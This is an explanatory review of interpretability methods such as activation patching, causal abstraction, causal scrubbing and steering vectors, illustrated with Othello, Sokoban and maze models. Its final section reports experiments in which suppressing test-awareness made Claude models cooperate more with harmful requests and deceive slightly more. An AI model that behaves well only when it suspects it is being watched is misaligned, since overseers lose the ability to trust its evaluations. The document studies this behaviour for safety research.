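It still correctly predicted behaviour. If the model picks out "Mary" because "John" is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. As a matched control, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "John" instead, and the rate was 0.4%.

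Researchers have since applied patching to much larger models. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, compared with about 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. Probes trained on the activations could read the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could read its letter only near the point where the model answered. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the early signal still tracked the option's content and not its letter. They then patched only the part of the activations that a probe reads, and report that the results also support the view that the model picks an option and later looks up its letter.

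### Editing the board inside a game model

Finding the heads that move a name shows where a computation happens, but testing a reason requires changing what the network represents as true and predicting what it will then do. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

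One explanation is that the model computes the current position and uses it to choose legal moves. Li and colleagues first trained probes to read each square's state from the activations, and in the best layer the probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. A probe can read information that a network never uses, so they then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They made this edit in every layer from the fourth onwards because later layers otherwise tended to undo it.

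Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so the explanation implies a specific new set of moves. Li and colleagues took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, against 2.68 when they compared the unedited predictions with the edited board. Each illegal move included means a legal one left out, so errors come in pairs, and the predictions were perfect in at least 94% of cases. The model can't have memorised what to do on boards that no legal game could reach, and on 1,000 of those the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

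In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same representation. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding a vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

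*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the resulting account as the model updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had found that late in the game, the model often has the right moves before the layer where the whole board is correct, so it may also use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Editing the board in late games still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The board is therefore a real reason for the model's moves, but perhaps not the only one in every position.

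### Editing an agent's plan

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and isn't trying to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that does have a goal, which is to solve levels of the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It learned by reinforcement learning, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a method for searching ahead. It still played as though it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

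The agent's network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The results usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. The arrows also became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps, as one would expect if it was still planning.

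To find out whether these plans guided its moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent, and in others they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. Each probe has a vector *w* for each of its possible answers, and the edit adds this vector to the activations *g* for a square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or box had followed it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five sets of probes.

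| Layer edited | Agent's route: plan vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: plan vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a different plan after the edit, with arrows along the rest of the long route. The edit supplied only the first of these arrows. The agent filled in the others and then followed them, so the edited squares seem to feed a planning process and not just trigger individual moves.

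The success rates are less specific evidence than the Othello results. The agent has only two routes, so anything that steers it away from the short one may send it along the long one. This could explain why random vectors worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, with large differences between vectors. The gap between plan vectors and random vectors is the better measure, and it is large everywhere except for boxes in the first layer.

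These results support explanations such as "it went left because it planned to go round the wall". They don't show why the agent's goal is to put boxes on targets, or whether it would still have that goal in a different game.

### When other components compensate

Patching can make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over within the same run, without any retraining.

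*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same behaviour in models recalling facts, where removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from that work, which would mean that removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this self-repair in several model families and sizes on ordinary training text. It varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect that was removed.

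A small drop after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing. Path patching can avoid the problem by changing only a head's direct route to the output, so the other heads never receive the altered signal and can't respond to it. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. Removing the main heads and their backups together can also avoid the problem. If the question is why the model gave a particular answer, the heads active in the original run matter more than the ones that would have replaced them.

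### Activations that never occur naturally

A patched run mixes activations from two inputs, and the mixture may be unlike anything the network normally computes. For example, two activations might always be equal, both 1 for landmarks in Paris and both −1 for landmarks in Rome. Copying only the first from a Paris run into a Rome run gives (1, −1), which never occurs naturally.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce combinations of activations that don't normally occur in the network. Some are harmless, such as when later layers read only one of the two activations. The paper calls others pernicious because they trigger a computation that the network wouldn't otherwise perform, and the tester mistakes the result for the network's normal behavior.

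*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It records the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of a component's activations on ordinary inputs, then measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from them:

*D* = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

By default, it flags any activation with *D* above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, and as harmless otherwise.

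Both thresholds need care. The typical distance *D* grows with the square root of the number of activations, so for a component with 100 of them, ordinary inputs already lie at a distance of about 10. Unless the tester rescales *D*, the test would flag nearly everything. A large effect from an unusual state isn't necessarily spurious. Some of Othello-GPT's edited boards were impossible positions, yet its moves were legal on them, which a disrupted network would be very unlikely to achieve by accident. A flag is better treated as a reason to run further tests, such as checking whether the output changes in the detailed way the explanation predicts.

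### A route that is normally dormant

Researchers often want to patch only the part of an activation that carries a particular concept. They choose a direction **v** of length 1 and copy only the component along it. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the components in runs A and B, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation in B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)**v**

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected without finding anything the network used. This illusion requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the runs but has no influence on the output, and a dormant direction, which could influence the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along a direction halfway between them uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the output through the dormant one.

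For example, suppose the activation is (2, 0) in run A and (−2, 0) in run B, and the output depends only on the second number. That number is 0 in both runs, so it can't cause any difference between their outputs. Now suppose we patch run B along **v** = (1, 1)/√2, replacing its component in that direction with run A's. The components are √2 in A and −√2 in B, so the patch adds 2√2 × **v**, or (2, 2), and run B's activation becomes (0, 2). The output changes because the second number is now 2. Copying the whole activation from A would have given (2, 0) and left the output unchanged.

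Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the name-choosing task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction elsewhere in the network that did carry this information, and confirmed its role with further experiments, so the problem doesn't affect every patch along a single direction.

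Wu and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these cases illusions. In a passage quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), they interpret well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This is a fair point about what a network can do, but a route that was dormant in the original run did not produce the behaviour in that run, so it can't supply the reason for it.

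Tanyel and Ayvaz use the whole activation as a control. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If the whole has an effect of 2 and one part has an effect of 5, the rest must have an effect of about −3. A part has a larger effect than the whole when it leaves out something that normally offsets part of its effect, so a larger effect is not by itself evidence that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

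Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training favors directions whose effect exceeds the network's own. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. This objection applies less to the vectors in Nanda and colleagues' Othello edits and in the Sokoban experiment, because they came from probes trained to read activations and were not selected for their effect on the moves.

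### Sampling error and the choice of interventions

A patching score is an average over a limited number of tests, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define in advance:

*θ* = average of *Y*(*X*, *I*), with *X* drawn from *D* and *I* drawn from *Π*

*Y* is a score between 0 and 1, such as the normalised effect clipped to that range. *D* is the range of inputs the claim covers, and *Π* is the range of interventions.

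If the tester fixes the number of tests *n* beforehand, the true average lies within √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 100 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.14, so a score of 0.75 means a true average between 0.61 and 0.89. This guarantee fails if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the tester checks. The simplest version widens the margin to ±0.26 for the same 100 tests. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in many of Asiaee's experiments.

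Searching through many components creates a similar problem. If each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 has its own 95% interval, about seven of those intervals could miss the true value by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction divides *δ* by the number of components.

On the name-choosing task, restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average, and 102 tests were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. Restoring just three name movers recovered 96.4%, and the same check took 110 tests. Both scores are reliable, but the three heads are plainly not the whole explanation. They score highly because their saved activations already contain the results of the earlier steps, as in the Nobel Peace example.

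The choice of interventions can affect a result more than the margin of error does. Asiaee tested how well a simplified version of a digit classifier matched the original when some internal values were swapped in both. The two agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure applies only to its own swap rate, so anyone claiming that the simplified version matches the original has to state which swaps the claim covers.

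Testers may also want to focus on interventions that look likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if some tests still come from *Π*, and weights each result by how likely its intervention was under *Π* relative to the actual sampling, so that the average still applies to the original range of interventions.

Asiaee says that none of this shows whether the score measures the right thing. Running more tests would never expose the illusory direction in the two-number example, because patching along it changes the output every time. Cutting scores off at 1 would also hide the scores above 1 that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, so testers should report the uncut scores as well.

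## Testing a complete account of the computation

Patching can show that a component matters, but an explanation of a whole computation has to describe which quantities the network computes and how they depend on each other. Researchers can test such an explanation by writing it as a simple model, then making the same edits to that model and the network. If the explanation is right, both outputs should change in the same way.

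### Making the same edit in two models

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One account of how it does this is

*s* = *a* + *b*, then output = *s* + *c*

The tester matches *s* to some part of the network, such as a group of activations in its second layer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run both models on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Both output 6.
2. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, *s* is now 9.
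3. Run the simple model on the base input again, but with *s* set to 9. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but with the matched activations copied from its source run. Check whether it outputs 12.

This is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a complete account predicts the exact result. If the network still outputs 6, the matched activations probably don't carry *s*. If it outputs 15, the activations probably carry the final total.

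One success is weak evidence for the account, because with these inputs the prediction is also 12 if the network starts by adding *b* and *c* (11 + 1) or *a* and *c* (10 + 2). The source input (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the three accounts, because the prediction is then 13 if the network adds *a* and *b* first, 16 if it adds *b* and *c* first, and 15 if it adds *a* and *c* first.

Causal abstraction is the general relation that these swaps test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it using an alignment, which matches each variable of the simple model to a part of the network and supplies a function *τ* that translates activations into the variable's values. The simple model *H* is a causal abstraction of the network *L* if, for every input *x* and every edit *i* to the matched parts,

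*τ*(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(i)(*τ*(*x*))

where the subscript marks the edit. Editing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and making it in the simple model.

Trained networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output. If they agree on 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.93. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, this measure depends only on the simple model's output, not on its variables or mechanisms. An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore swaps activations between pairs of prompts and maps which prompts are interchangeable, to show where an account holds and where it fails. One of its experiments used 512 prompts.

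### Finding the matching part

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. With rounded numbers, it computes

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Importing *p* from the source should change the answer to "true". If the tester matches *p* to *h*₁ and copies it across, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false", so the account seems to fail.

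But the combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *p*, apart from rounding, and −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ equals *q*. If the tester swaps the first combination and converts back, *h*₁ is 0.60 and *h*₂ is 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted. The network does represent *p* and *q* separately, but along directions that each combine both neurons.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions automatically. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

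*h*′ = *R*ᵀ[(1 − *M*) ⊙ *Rh*_base + *M* ⊙ *Rh*_source]

Here *R* is the rotation, and *M* is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the rest. The search compares the network's output after each swap with the simple model's prediction, then adjusts *R* to reduce the error. Both models stay fixed. In the original version, the tester chooses how many coordinates to swap, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns that number too.

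Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that sees four objects and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal: (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). The obvious account is that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another is that it stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step. Both accounts give the right answer for every input, so only an edit to the network's internal state can distinguish them.

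In the first layer of a 16-neuron-wide network, the search reached an accuracy of 1.00 for the two-equalities account and 0.52 for the first-object account, where guessing would give about 0.5. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60 for the two-equalities account. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation, which could inflate them. However, the first-object account was fitted the same way and still scored close to chance.

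The researchers then checked whether the part matched to "*w* = *x*" merely stored the first object's identity. Their attempt to find that identity within it scored only 0.51, so the network seems to represent whether the two objects are the same.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The account included a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". This variable matched part of the ninth layer with an accuracy of 1.00. But that part could be split into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words rather than the relation between them, even though the variable for the relation had matched perfectly.

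### Scrambling what should not matter

A complete account also implies which information is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an account by replacing everything that is irrelevant according to the account and measuring how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the account, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the tester can make these replacements:

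- A's activation can come from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
- B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once. It also scrambles the second and third numbers that feed into A, because the account implies that A ignores them. D ends up combining activations from unrelated runs, but should still give the right answer. The score is

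performance recovered = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_original)

where *L* is the network's loss and "shuffled" means that the correct answers have been randomly reassigned. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm.

Chan and colleagues tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. They claimed that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% when they added a claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they added one about the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. More detailed accounts have more chances to fail because they permit more replacements. In this test, a single run could use up to 51 different inputs.

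They also examined induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. This rose to 86% after they let information flow along several more routes, such as comparing three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A vague account can score 100% by treating every input as relevant to every component, because this permits no replacements. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers later admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the numbers mean. In a retrospective review, also posted as a comment, one of the authors wrote that the poor scores were important in persuading the team to stop working on interpretability. A reader replied that an account of a small network for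 modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test.

Causal scrubbing can also miss errors. If the shorter corridor is always the brighter one in the data, the hypotheses "the robot tracks length" and "the robot tracks light" permit exactly the same replacements and get the same score. An incomplete account can even score better because of what it leaves out. Suppose a network uses a shortcut and has other components that suppress the shortcut when it doesn't apply. On data where the shortcut always applies, those components only hurt performance, so scrambling them improves it, and the test doesn't reveal that the account omits them.

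### Several accounts of one network

Even if an account gets a perfect score, a different account might score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check a huge number of possible accounts. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

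They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly, and listed the consistent ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 accounts in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matchings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

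The first total makes the problem look larger than it is, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. The second result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

Larger networks had more accounts, with the median number of matchings rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, up to about four gates, but did not eliminate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

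More varied edits can sometimes distinguish a complete account from partial ones that reproduce the same behaviour. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two components A and B each copy an input *X*, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce this behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit would leave a tie between A and B and reject the circuit with both, which is the only complete account. But if *X* is 1 and the tester sets A to 0, the A-only circuit gives an output of 0, while the real network still outputs 1 because of B. Setting B to 0 instead refutes the B-only circuit in the same way.

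The problem also occurs in ordinary language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make and found the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

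A method can produce several accounts without being at fault. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), networks sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, in which case two accounts may each describe part of what happens. Accounts can also differ only in detail. For example, "it adds *a* and *b*" and "it adds them digit by digit" could both be true of the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit can have a different interpretation at each level of abstraction, and that this is unavoidable if interpretations are to be compared meaningfully. Multiple accounts are more troubling when they contradict each other at the same level of detail.

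### When the matching does the work

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, which can only change the directions in which the tester looks. Sutter and colleagues used more flexible matchings to fit an algorithm to language models with random weights. They also proved that, with no limit on the matching, any algorithm that solves a task can pass the interchange test on any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations would produce it.

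This is because each input then leaves a distinct pattern of activations. A complicated enough matching can identify the input from that pattern, as a lookup table would, and compute the simple model's variables itself. After a swap, it can supply whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer. Such a matching could fit "first add *a* and *b*" to a network that actually adds *b* and *c* first.

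Their experiments show that training can find such matchings. In the task with four objects, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. A flexible matching scored nearly perfectly in all three layers, which removed the evidence about where the network stored the equalities. The most flexible matchings also scored above 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give 50%.

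Sutter and colleagues also followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as it learned the name-choosing task. The model began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible matching fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout. When the matching used rotations instead, the fit improved roughly in line with the model's ability.

That seems a good reason to allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. There is strong evidence that networks store some information in ways no rotation can isolate, so a test with this restriction could also reject a true account.

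Simple matchings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English model that correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". An added neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but isn't connected to anything later in the network. A matching can use a direction halfway between this neuron and the one the model uses for singular and plural. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the verb towards "are". The swap seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender for this.

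This resembles the illusion in which a patch activates a dormant route, but here the model normally uses the route to the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found cases of this in pretrained models, for both verb agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear matchings slightly more flexible than rotations.

Testing on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible matching on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A matching that works like a lookup table has no entries for new names. The new cases have to differ in kind from those used for fitting, because flexible matchings succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. This test would not reveal the problem in the gender example, since the added neuron would also record the gender of unfamiliar nouns. Observing the unedited model would reveal it, because the model writes "is"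 after both "the man" and "the woman".

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Almost any system seems to qualify if the mapping between its physical states and the computation is contrived enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to make the question precise, and argue that the choice of mapping is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. An account is better supported when it correctly predicts the effects of edits and inputs that weren't used to fit it.

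### Which claims the evidence supports

Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters if an account predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it. It may not matter for some purposes, but two accounts that agree on every tested case can disagree on the next one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that success on a test justifies a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test and then fail elsewhere.

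They sort evidence using Pearl's distinction between associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept from the activations | The activations carry information about the concept | Whether the network uses that information |
| Patching or removing a part changes behaviour on average | This edit has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether the part is necessary, whether other parts could do the same job, and what happens on new prompts |
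| A particular edit would have changed the output for one prompt | What that edit would have done in that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. A typical example is calling a set of components "the circuit" after showing only that removing it changes the output. They call these potential gaps because verbs such as "encodes" may just be the field's usual wording.

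Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific edit to the activations. A tester can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else fixed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

Counterfactuals about reasons are harder to test. To learn whether a purchasing agent would still have chosen vendor A if it had not believed A was cheaper, the tester needs an edit that changes only this belief. The tester derives that edit from the matching between the belief and the activations, so the answer is only as reliable as the matching.

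## Steering a representation

Writing and testing a complete account of a computation takes a lot of work. Steering tests a narrower claim, such as that a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The tester adds or removes a direction in the model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. This can weaken the model's suspicion without changing the text it reads, whereas editing a transcript changes both.

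### Finding a direction and applying it

Testers usually begin with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt in each pair might describe a test, and the other an ordinary conversation. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the standard calculation:

*d*ᵢ = *h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)

**v** = *d̄* / ‖*d̄*‖

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's activations in a chosen layer at the end of prompt *x*, and *d*ᵢ is the difference in activations between the two prompts in pair *i*. The average difference is *d̄*, and dividing it by its length gives a direction **v** of length 1. Averaging helps because the prompts in a pair always differ in other ways too, and with many pairs these accidental differences should partly cancel. A sparse autoencoder also gives directions, one for each of its features.

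The tester can then add a multiple *c* of the direction or project it out:

Adding: *h*′ = *h* + *c***v**

Projecting out: *h*′ = *h* − (**v**·*h*)**v**

The quantity **v**·*h* measures how much of the direction the activations already contain. If *h* is (3, 4) and **v** is (1, 0), then **v**·*h* is 3. Adding with *c* = 2 gives (5, 4), and projecting out gives (0, 4). Subtracting a fixed amount may not remove exactly what was there. For example, adding with *c* = −5 gives (−2, 4), which pushes the component along **v** past zero to the opposite side.

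Finally, the tester measures the behaviour at several edit strengths, because a weak edit may do nothing and a very strong one produces garbled text. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), for instance, used multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.

### A maze agent with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

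Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They took about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the two separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps between them, so cheese that was close in a straight line seemed to attract the agent even when the path to it was long.

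They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. They compared the grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels carried the cheese's location, the researchers patched in activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place, the matched control. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry something else.

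Next, the researchers edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited position and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they scored the direct path to each target by

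(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the agent takes the *k*th step correctly. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means about a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target without a wrong move (0.647¹⁰), although the agent could still arrive by a detour. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

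The researchers also steered the whole layer with a "cheese vector", calculated as the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both changes.

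These results support the explanation that the agent went to the cheese because of where the cheese was. They are also evidence against attributing a single goal to the agent, since its behaviour depended on both the cheese and the corner, to degrees that varied with the maze. They are weaker evidence about what the agent wants. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as the agent not seeing the cheese. In Davidson's terms, the edit may have removed the belief that cheese was there and left the desire for it intact. The edit to channel 55 can be interpreted similarly, because the agent behaved as if the cheese had moved. To change only the desire, an edit would have to stop the agent from going to the cheese while the rest of the network still represented the cheese's location.

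### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

If a language model behaves well because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic reports an experiment of this kind in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, representations of ideas such as fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that suppressing one representation left the rate of misaligned behaviour unchanged, while suppressing another raised it to 8%.

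For Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic tried four directions. The most effective came from a matched pair of sentences, one about an AI in a simulated test conversation and the other about an AI in an ordinary one. The control directions came from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic subtracted each direction in every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle layer. This was about the largest size that didn't make the model produce strange outputs.

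In long simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, subtracting the most effective direction made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The model mainly cooperated more with users' harmful requests and with harmful standing instructions. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures. This fits the hypothesis, since a direction that barely reduces suspicion should have little effect on behaviour.

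In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed close to zero whichever direction was used for steering, even where mentions of a test fell sharply. Anthropic also looked for unspoken suspicion in the blackmail test, using a tool that describes activations in words. Steering reduced the signs of suspicion, but they remained fairly common. If the model still suspected a test, we can't tell from its good behaviour what it would do without that suspicion.

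Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of Opus 4.6 without steering. In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

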